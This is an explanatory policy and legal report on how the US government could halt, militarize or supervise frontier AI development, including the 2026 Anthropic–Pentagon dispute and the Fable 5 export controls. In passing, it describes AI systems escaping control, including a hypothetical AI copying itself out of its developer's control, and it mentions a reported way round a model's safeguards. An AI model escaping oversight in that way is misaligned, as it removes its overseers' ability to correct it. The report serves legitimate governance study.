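# After a government takes over superintelligence development: halting it, giving it to the military, or supervising the companies

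## What state control of advanced AI means

State control of advanced AI is a government's power to decide who may train, keep and use the most capable AI systems in its territory. Governments already have some of this power through export rules, contracts and safety testing. A government that had all of it would have to choose whether to stop development, hand it to the military, or let the companies continue with officials making the decisions. The debate is mostly about the United States, where several of the leading developers are based, though other governments could face the same choice.

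Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable AI models of their time. Training a model means running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its billions of internal numbers to improve its output. These numbers are called model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model. Compute means the chips and the data centres that house them.

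Compute is easier for a government to control than weights. Large data centres are hard to hide, so officials can find them and cut the power. Weights are a file that can be copied, so soldiers could occupy every building a developer owns and still miss a copy. Much of a developer's ability also depends on tacit knowledge, the skills its staff have never written down, which the government could lose if they resigned.

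The prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field of thought, raises the stakes. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it "is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of it, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot correct. A government might fear that, which would be a reason to stop development, or it might fear that somebody else will control the system first, which would be a reason to continue development under its own control. A government with both fears will find them hard to reconcile.

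On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered US agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports. The new official name covers AI of every kind. This report uses "superintelligence", written as one word, in its older and much narrower sense.

### Ownership and control

Ownership of a company is a poor guide to who makes its decisions, though people tend to picture a state takeover as a purchase or a seizure. Two recent American deals show why ownership and control can differ.

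In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion for 9.9 percent of the company. Intel describes the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and no governance or information rights, and it agreed to vote with the board, with limited exceptions. In U.S. Steel, which the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought the same year, the government has a single preferred share, S&P Global reported. It is a "golden share", which lets its holder veto certain decisions however little of the company the holder owns. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the share lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and block cuts to promised investment. U.S. Steel also needs the president's consent to move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, change its name, shut factories or send jobs abroad (Fortune,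 2025).

The U.S. government has far more formal say at U.S. Steel, where it holds one share, than at Intel, where its $8.9 billion investment bought none. But its powers at U.S. Steel are mostly vetoes, and a veto can keep a factory open without deciding what the managers make there. At Intel, the formal terms leave out the pressure around the deal. Trump announced the investment days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

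A government can also get what it wants from a company without owning shares in it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, brought back the chief executive it had let go less than two weeks earlier. The government owned no part of Nvidia, but the board acted under intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026). Lobbying is still weaker than a legal power, because Nvidia's directors could have refused, whereas a government in full control would not have needed their agreement.

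A better way to describe control is to list the main decisions and find out who makes each one. These powers are decision rights, and six matter most for frontier AI:

- Custody is possession of the weights: who stores them, guards them and can copy them.
- Access is the choice of who may use a model, from one agency to the general public.
- Release is the decision to put a model on the market or publish its weights. Nobody can reverse publication once outsiders have downloaded the file.
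- Training covers starting, pausing and ending the runs that produce new models.
- Staffing covers hiring, dismissal and security clearances, and in practice the budget goes with it.
- Shutdown is the power to switch off a model already in use.

Different parties can hold different rights over the same model. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. According to The Cairo Review's June 2026 analysis, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, was reportedly also using the model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. Although the agency had access, Anthropic still made the decisions about training and staff.

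Cloud companies complicate state control further because frontier developers often rent compute from them. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted US officials to a possible way of misusing another Anthropic model, Fable 5, before the government temporarily restricted the model. The Cairo Review concludes that control over release may end up split among developers, cloud companies and governments. If a state took over the developers but not the cloud companies, those companies could still shut off the compute that the developers rent.

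China is perhaps the best example of why state control means more than ownership. Its government can steer private AI companies through registration rules, cybersecurity reviews, state purchasing and the allocation of compute, so it has little need to seize them, and it has reasons not to. The Cairo Review argues that a nationalized lab could fall behind, even with privileged access to state compute, if it lost its best researchers or slowed down to satisfy a bureaucracy. The same worry applies to any government that can command a company more easily than it can replace its staff.

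### From reporting duties to seizure

Soft nationalization covers a wide range of arrangements between ordinary regulation and outright seizure, in which the state gains increasing control through contracts, orders, licences and stakes, without full public ownership. A government can demand reports, limit training runs, vet customers, impose security rules, screen employees or buy shares, and it can take these steps one at a time as its worries grow. Because no single step need look like a takeover, regulation and nationalization are hard to tell apart while the process is under way.

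The Cairo Review lists the likely American steps in order. The first is visibility, where developers report on their models and large computing clusters, disclose incidents and submit to evaluations. The second is conditional permission, where the government has a say over some deployments, restricts the release of model weights and decides who counts as a trusted user. The third is operational integration, with classified development work, secure facilities for selected models and officials directing some of the computing capacity. The government would seriously consider hard nationalization, the formal seizure of companies, only if these steps failed to satisfy it or after a crisis.

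Four kinds of event could speed things up, on this account:

- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for instance in cyberattack or biology;
- officials learn of a major training run or jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it for themselves;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models and demand assured access;
- a rival state makes a breakthrough.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 over military uses of its models was an early sign of the third.

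The main arguments against expecting outright seizure are practical. The government would have to settle compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional questions, none of them quickly, and the developers are tied to cloud contracts, energy deals and consumer products. How much these obstacles matter depends on how frightened the government is. The legal costs will deter officials who think of AI as an important industry, but probably not those who believe that one company is months from superintelligence. The Cairo Review expects private ownership to last unless a sudden leap in capability changes the politics.

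Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, thinks nationalization has already begun, through equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing, export controls, compute allocation, public wealth funds and national-security vetoes. Only some of these give the state control. A veto moves a decision from a company to the state, while a wealth fund holding non-voting shares moves only money. Kalash wants public stakes held in a separate fund with voting rights capped or suspended, fearing that governments would otherwise shield the companies they partly own or use them for surveillance. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, describes proposals for non-voting public shares, which would spread AI profits among citizens without giving the state control, and for golden shares, which would let governments step in when public safety is at risk.

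A state takeover happens when the final say over all frontier AI work in a country passes from the developers to the government, whoever owns the companies. A company might want to start a training run that officials oppose, or sell a model that officials want kept under guard. If the officials would win every such dispute, with every developer, without needing anyone's consent, a takeover has happened.

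Ordinary licensing does not meet this test. A drug company needs approval before it sells a medicine, but it chooses which medicines to develop and can challenge a refusal in court. AI licences with fixed criteria would leave developers in much the same position. If officials could refuse any training run for any reason and also direct the work, licensing would amount to a takeover. Seizing one developer while its rivals carried on would not meet the test either. Reasonable people could disagree about whether China meets it. The Chinese government could probably win any dispute with the country's AI companies, but the companies seem to make most of the daily decisions.

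### The three options

In a halt, the state orders frontier AI development suspended, either for a fixed period or indefinitely. In a military transfer, the armed forces take custody and command of the weights, compute and work. Under supervised company operation, the companies keep their staff and facilities and do the work, but state officials make the final decisions. The table shows who holds each right in the simplest version of each arrangement.

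| Decision right | Halt | Military transfer | Supervised company operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custody of weights | Company, unless the order also impounds them | Armed forces | Company, under state security rules |
| Access | Company, for models already in use | Military command | State officials |
| Release | State, if the order covers finished models; otherwise company | Military command | State officials |
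| Training | State, which refuses it | Military command | State officials approve; company carries out |
| Staffing and budget | Company | Military command, with civilians under contract | Company from day to day; officials can overrule it |
| Shutdown | State for training runs; company for models in use, unless the order names them | Military command | State officials order; company staff carry out |

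A halt transfers the fewest rights to the government, only a veto over development. Someone has to enforce the order, but nobody in government has to know how to train a model. The strongest existing models would remain on company servers, so officials must specify in the order whether customers can keep using them. Military control and company supervision both require officials to direct the work as well as forbid some of it. They differ in whether people in a military chain of command or employees of a private firm carry out the instructions.

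Under supervised operation, a company can look unchanged from outside, and the same executives may still speak for it. If they keep their titles and public role but can no longer make or block the main decisions, the arrangement has become figurehead leadership. A government could also merge several projects into one, a step known as centralization. This is a separate choice that could go with either military transfer or supervised operation.

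Governments can also combine the options. One government might halt new training for six months while the armed forces guard the existing weights, then let the companies resume under supervision. Another might leave commercial models with the companies and move only cyberattack work to the military. Asking which option a government has picked can therefore mislead, since it may have picked different options for different rights over the technology.

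### How far the United States had gone by December 2026

As of December 6, 2026, the US government had not taken control of advanced AI development. It had become more involved with the developers, mostly by agreement. An executive order in June set up a voluntary way for developers to give officials access to new models before release, which The Cairo Review calls "state access without formal state control". The government went further that month when it restricted Fable 5, but the restriction was temporary and Anthropic kept control of the rest of its work.

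The broadest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump announced on September 29. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Nobody can enforce it in court, although the text leaves open turning its measures into law later.

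In early December the companies agreed dates with the administration's AI task force. By December 31 each is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and by then the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet, in the White House wording reported by CNA (2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. There is no common government-appointed auditor. The accord does not transfer any of the six decision rights, and if an auditor found something alarming, the company's own board would decide how to respond.

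Public ownership has also been under discussion. In June, days after Senator Bernie Sanders had made a similar case from the left, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). According to Mint, it emerged in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed offering the government 5 percent of the company and had suggested that other leading developers put similar stakes into a government-run fund. By December the government held stakes in 41 companies across the economy, by a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank, and Trump was reportedly considering one in Nvidia, according to CBS News. If any of these deals goes through, the terms of the stake will matter more than its size, because a passive 5 percent of OpenAI would leave the company's managers deciding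 what to train, while a single golden share, which can carry veto rights, might not.

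## What US law allows a government to do with an AI company

No US statute sets out how the government could take over an AI company. A president would have to rely on laws written for steel, munitions and foreign trade, and the companies could challenge each order in court. In 2026 officials threatened Anthropic with one of these laws and used others against it, so there is now some evidence of how they apply to AI companies.

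### Why the president needs a statute

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared that a steel shortage would hurt the war effort, so on April 8 he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The companies sued. A district judge ruled for them at the end of April, and the Supreme Court upheld the ruling on June 2 by six votes to three.

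Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, began from the rule that a president's power to issue an order must come from either an act of Congress or the Constitution. He found no act that authorized Truman's order. Some laws did permit seizures, but Truman had not met their conditions, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize plants in labour disputes. Black held that the Constitution did not authorize the order either, because command of the armed forces did not extend to taking private property to keep factories working, and a president's duty to carry out the laws did not include making them.

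Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. In Jackson's view, a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is weakest when the president acts against the will of Congress, and the president can then win only if the Constitution denies Congress power over the matter. Jackson put the steel seizure in this weakest group.

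A president who seized an AI developer without a statute could argue that Congress has never rejected such a power, so the case belongs in Jackson's middle group. That might work, but Truman lost during a war, and under Black's reasoning silence from Congress is not enough. Speed may help the government more than that argument. The government held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled, and officials could copy a set of model weights in much less time. Truman could return the mills, but a court could hardly be sure that it had recovered every copy of the weights.

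### The Defense Production Act

In 1950, because of the Korean War, Congress passed the Defense Production Act to let the president direct private industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the act's several powers, which differ greatly in strength.

The most familiar power is the priority order, which puts the government ahead of other customers. Officials would get the same model, only sooner. The government regularly uses priority orders in defence purchasing, and nobody seriously disputes its authority to do so. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for national defence. The government used allocation to ration copper and aluminium in the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during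 the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have hardly tested these broader powers, though, and James Baker, a legal scholar and former military appeals judge, has found that the government has barely used allocation since the 1950s.

For AI, much depends on whether officials want an existing product or a new one. Suppose a developer sells a model under a contract that forbids certain uses, and the government demands the model without those terms. Officials would say that the weights are the same and only the contract terms differ. The developer would reply that it doesn't sell an unrestricted model to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation helps the government in this dispute. Forced retraining is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product, and the Act's regulations normally let a company refuse orders for things it does not supply. The government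 could still lose, but it would have a better case than the FBI had in 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI was relying on a procedural statute, whereas this Act expressly allows compulsion.

The Act might also support a partial halt. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government could claim so much compute for its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model, but notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. The president can control the general civilian market in a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption. Advanced chips might meet this test, but because the Act exists to supply the armed forces, an order to leave every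 chip idle would be much harder to justify than an order to hand the chips over.

The Defense Production Act would not support a military transfer. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. A president who now used the Act to seize a developer would be claiming the lapsed power, which is a bad position under *Youngstown*. Officials can use the Act to order work from the company, with criminal penalties for refusal, but they can't use it to run the company by appointing managers or dismissing staff.

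A more basic problem is that the Act's main powers are temporary. The extension in force in early 2026 ran only through September of that year, so any order after that date needs another extension.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already a willing military supplier when the government threatened it with the Act. Defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and its terms for military users allowed even offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor enforce the contract by technical means. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most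 of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies. The department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It's hard to see how both threats could be sincere, because the military can't both need Anthropic and consider it too dangerous to buy from.

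Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some up to six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He formalised the designation on March 3. The next morning one of his under secretaries was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei, and wrote "I think we are very close here." The government did not carry out its threat to use the Defense Production Act.

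Hegseth relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713, from a 2018 law on government purchasing, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

The California court provisionally blocked the section 3252 designation on March 26, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief in the other case. Judge Rita Lin struck the designation down on August 27, which Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called a major legal victory for the company. Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing beforehand. She also found that section 3252 did not cover Anthropic's conduct and did not let Hegseth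 forbid contractors to deal with the company on unrelated work.

The government had little evidence. Its whole justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed, and the government did not dispute, that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. Lin also pointed to the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model, which made little sense if officials believed the company was a saboteur.

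The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered section 4713 and reached the opposite result. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on. It weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority's central holding was that Anthropic is "manipulating" the product when it trains Claude to decline certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

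By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority considered it sufficient that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that this reading would let officials blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful terms they disliked. She seems to be right that the reading is this broad, since almost every software company decides what its product will refuse to do, and most can update it.

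The rulings are compatible on the statutes, which are worded differently, but they conflict on free speech. Lin concluded that the government was punishing criticism. The D.C. majority saw a dispute over contract terms and noted that the Pentagon had kept dealing with Anthropic through years of public advocacy. The majority's account explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it explains less well why Hegseth banned contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, which was at issue in the California case.

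The D.C. ruling may not last. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

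Blacklisting a company does almost nothing to help a government take it over. Anthropic lost a customer but kept its weights, staff and training plans, and the D.C. Circuit noted reports that its valuation had since passed $900 billion. The threat of a blacklist may matter more than the blacklist itself. Other leading developers had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and Rozenshtein quotes Baker's observation that having a power available is sometimes enough leverage.

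### Export controls and the June order

Export controls took away Anthropic's power to decide who could use its models, which the Pentagon had not done. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law, lets the Commerce Department require a licence before sensitive technology is exported, and releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export. The department can also privately notify one company that particular dealings now need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has done this fairly regularly over chip sales to China, but never on the scale it tried in June 2026.

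On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that officials had heard of a way round the models' safeguards and feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

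On June 26 the government exempted a group of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic added safeguards, and the company said access would return on July 1, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the legal basis, which was shaky. Lutnick cited a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence users in countries of concern. But Commerce had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its own published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014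 suggested otherwise. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. The military intelligence rule also names particular countries, while the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

The government secured eighteen days of compliance with its order without any court ruling on the legal theory behind it. Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable 5, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. The official in charge of export controls told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, S&P Global reported.

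Officials can use export controls to forbid a company from doing something but not to compel it to act, so they could not use them to transfer weights to the armed forces. Lutnick's letter did not stop Anthropic from training new models, but it did cut off foreign employees' access to the company's best existing models. A longer-lasting order of the same kind could therefore slow a developer with many foreign researchers. For supervised operation, licence conditions might give officials some control over access and release, if courts accept that a model on a server counts as an export.

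The order's main effect may have been on the other developers. That month's executive order expressly creates no compulsory licence, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) points out, but OpenAI reportedly held back the wider release of GPT-5.6 when the administration asked. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government's framework for new models is voluntary in name only. That describes the pressure fairly, though a developer can still legally refuse.

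### Emergency powers and plant seizures

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is also permanent. Once a president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, the government can block or regulate dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. It uses this power mostly for sanctions, but could also use it to keep foreign customers and investors away from an AI developer. An ambitious government lawyer might argue that a few foreign shareholders are enough for the Act to cover the whole company, though courts would probably resist that argument. The Supreme Court recently struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs, and Rozenshtein takes the ruling as a sign that judges are sceptical when officials find vast powers in vague wording. The Act also exempts information and informational materials, and this helped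 block Trump's attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. It allows confiscation only of foreign property, and only during armed hostilities or after an attack on the United States.

A section of the Military Selective Service Act, the law behind the draft, comes much closer to a takeover power. It dates from 1948 and is still in force. The president may order articles or materials from any plant, mine or other facility if Congress has authorised them exclusively for the armed forces or for atomic energy work. If the owner refuses, fails to deliver on time or won't accept a reasonable price, the president may take immediate possession of the facility and have any government agency run it to produce what the government needs. The government must pay fair compensation. A separate military statute grants a similar power when the country is at war or war is imminent.

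In principle, this power could support either a military transfer or supervised operation. The agency in charge could be the Pentagon or a civilian department, and it could keep the company's managers, as governments did at many plants they seized in wartime. But the power may not cover AI. Model weights may not be "articles or materials", and a chatbot sold to the public is not something Congress has bought exclusively for the military. The government's best chance would be to order a purpose-built military model and wait for the developer to refuse. Even then, it could seize the facility only to produce the goods it had ordered, not to stop development. The developer could also avoid seizure by filling the order.

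### New legislation

Congress could remove most of these doubts. Its power over interstate commerce would let it license or suspend training runs, and it could put frontier AI under public control by statute, as it did with nuclear technology in 1946.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that raises the possibility of nationalization. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without taking part, with fines of at least $1 million a day. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the department would also have to draw up options for overseeing or preventing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

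Even if the bill passed, nobody could use it to seize a company. Officials would send Congress a plan, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry out the drastic parts. The testing requirement is stronger than the phrase that catches headlines, because it would give a federal department the power to keep a model off the market.

### Paying for it, and keeping the staff

Even if a statute clearly authorises a seizure, the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. This is normally the property's market value. The owner can sue for it after the seizure, so the requirement makes a seizure expensive but doesn't prevent it. Model weights and training methods would probably count as property, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can. At its reported valuation of $900 billion,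 Anthropic alone would cost about as much as a year of US defence spending.

The government might owe AI companies almost nothing for halting their work. In 1942 it ordered nonessential gold mines to close so that their miners and equipment could serve the war effort. The Supreme Court held in 1958 that it owed the owners no compensation because it had closed the mines without taking them over. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, which is an action that requires compensation under the Constitution. An indefinite halt would be more likely to require compensation, since judges weigh the owner's losses and expectations against the reason for the rule. Supervising the companies while they keep operating could also prove expensive, since in 1951 the Court treated the wartime seizure of a coal mine as a taking even though the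 owner's managers had stayed on.

Free speech is a more uncertain limit. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unlawful restraint on speech, though the full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. Developers could make the same argument against licences to publish weights, but the government could reply that people don't read weights as they do source code. The Supreme Court accepted in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. The free-speech objection is strongest against forced retraining, where officials would dictate what a model says, and against a licensing system with vague criteria and no prompt appeal. It is much weaker against a cap on compute that applies regardless of a model's purpose.

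The Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, and American courts do not order people to keep working for an employer, so researchers could resign on the day of a takeover. The government could hold them to secrecy and limit what they share abroad. It could offer them more money to stay, but they could still refuse. Congress could in theory restore the authority to draft people, which expired in 1973, but conscripting a few thousand unwilling scientists seems a poor way to get careful work out of them. The law makes it far easier to stop researchers from working, as the June order did when it kept foreign staff away from models they were willing to work on.

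In the table, "settled" means the government clearly has the power, "contested" means it has an argument that courts might reject, and "missing" means no law gives it the power.

| Power | Halt | Military transfer | Supervised company operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, if extended past September 2026 | Contested: allocating compute away from other developers | Missing: the power to requisition lapsed in 1953 | Settled for priority orders; contested for retraining; missing for management |
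| Export controls | Contested for remote access; missing for training by Americans | Missing | Contested, and only for access and release |
| Emergency economic powers | Contested, and only through foreign interests | Missing | Missing |
| Plant-seizure provisions | Missing | Contested: needs a refused military order | Contested: needs a refused military order |
| New legislation | Missing until Congress acts | Missing until Congress acts | Missing until Congress acts |

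## Suspending all development

A government with the final say over frontier AI can order development to stop. The order needs to specify what stops, for how long, who must comply and what would end the halt. It could ban new training but leave existing chatbots running, or it could require every advanced model in the country to be switched off.

### What a halt covers

A halt could cover up to five activities:

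- training, including the extra training that developers use to improve a finished model;
- internal use, where a company runs its own models, for instance to write code for their successors;
- public service, meaning the chatbots and other products that customers already use;
- research into better training methods, some of which needs few chips;
- publication of weights, code and findings.

An order that covered only training would leave a large gap, because staff could spend the halt designing better methods with help from the models they already had, then apply them all when it ended. Internal use of models is easy to overlook because the public never sees it, but frontier models now write some of their own internal code, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

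If a halt had a fixed end date, companies would keep their teams together and their chips ready, but if it were open-ended, investors and researchers would start to leave, which would make the halt more effective and also harder to reverse. Officials must also decide whether the halt covers universities, small firms and the government's own laboratories. Exempting the armed forces would give the government a monopoly, which is a different policy from a halt. To end the halt, officials could name a date, require a vote in Congress or wait for an expert body to find that work can safely resume. If they set no condition, the halt will probably last until a president loses interest in it.

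People also use the word "pause" for milder policies. A release ban keeps new models off the market while developers continue to build and test them. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for one by comparing AI with medicines, which companies develop freely but cannot sell until they have tested them for safety. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a government power that would also be a release ban if officials used it only on finished models. A speed limit lets development continue with compulsory delays. In November 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a powerful new model help build the next one.

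Unlike a halt, permanent abolition has no end condition. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Their ban would last longer than a halt but might cover less, since Casar describes its target as AI "too powerful for humans to control". A new group called Irreplaceable, modeled on the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s, wants all frontier development to stop. Its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws, so the group is asking for a halt rather than abolition.

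### Plans for a full stop

A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done the most detailed work on how to halt AI development. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) distinguish the ability to stop, which they call an "Off Switch", from a "Halt", a global moratorium on developing and deploying frontier systems. The Off Switch consists of the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. For now they ask governments only to build the Off Switch, because they accept that most of the world does not yet want a Halt.

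Barnett and Scher expect a Halt to have up to three stages. In an emergency, such as an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control, governments would first deal with the immediate danger. A short-term pause of months or years would follow, and the United States might begin it alone. The last stage is a moratorium that binds every country for years or decades. Narrow AI systems for biology and medicine could continue throughout. Governments would lift the moratorium once they had "justified confidence" that advanced AI would not cause a catastrophe. Barnett and Scher concede that the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap for reaching that confidence.

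In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which is close to an Off Switch. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The AI commentator Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Signing did not imply support for a halt, which Amodei, for one, opposes.

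MIRI's team has also drafted a treaty for a Halt, with numerical limits on training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about four times as many operations to train. People could keep using existing AI systems, but governments would ban research that advances towards superintelligence.

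*AI 2040*, a scenario published in 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, instead recommends "Plan A", in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030. It also sketches "Plan S", which would shut everything down. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the group sympathises with Plan S but does not recommend it, because such a deal would be unstable and hard to get governments to accept. Nate Soares of MIRI prefers Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot". He doubts that Plan A would work as written, since people working with AI on safety would probably settle on wrong answers. In an online discussion of the scenario, however, AI Futures Project called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

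### Carrying out the order

No government has ever shut down a frontier AI industry, but one that already controlled the projects could probably do it in five steps.

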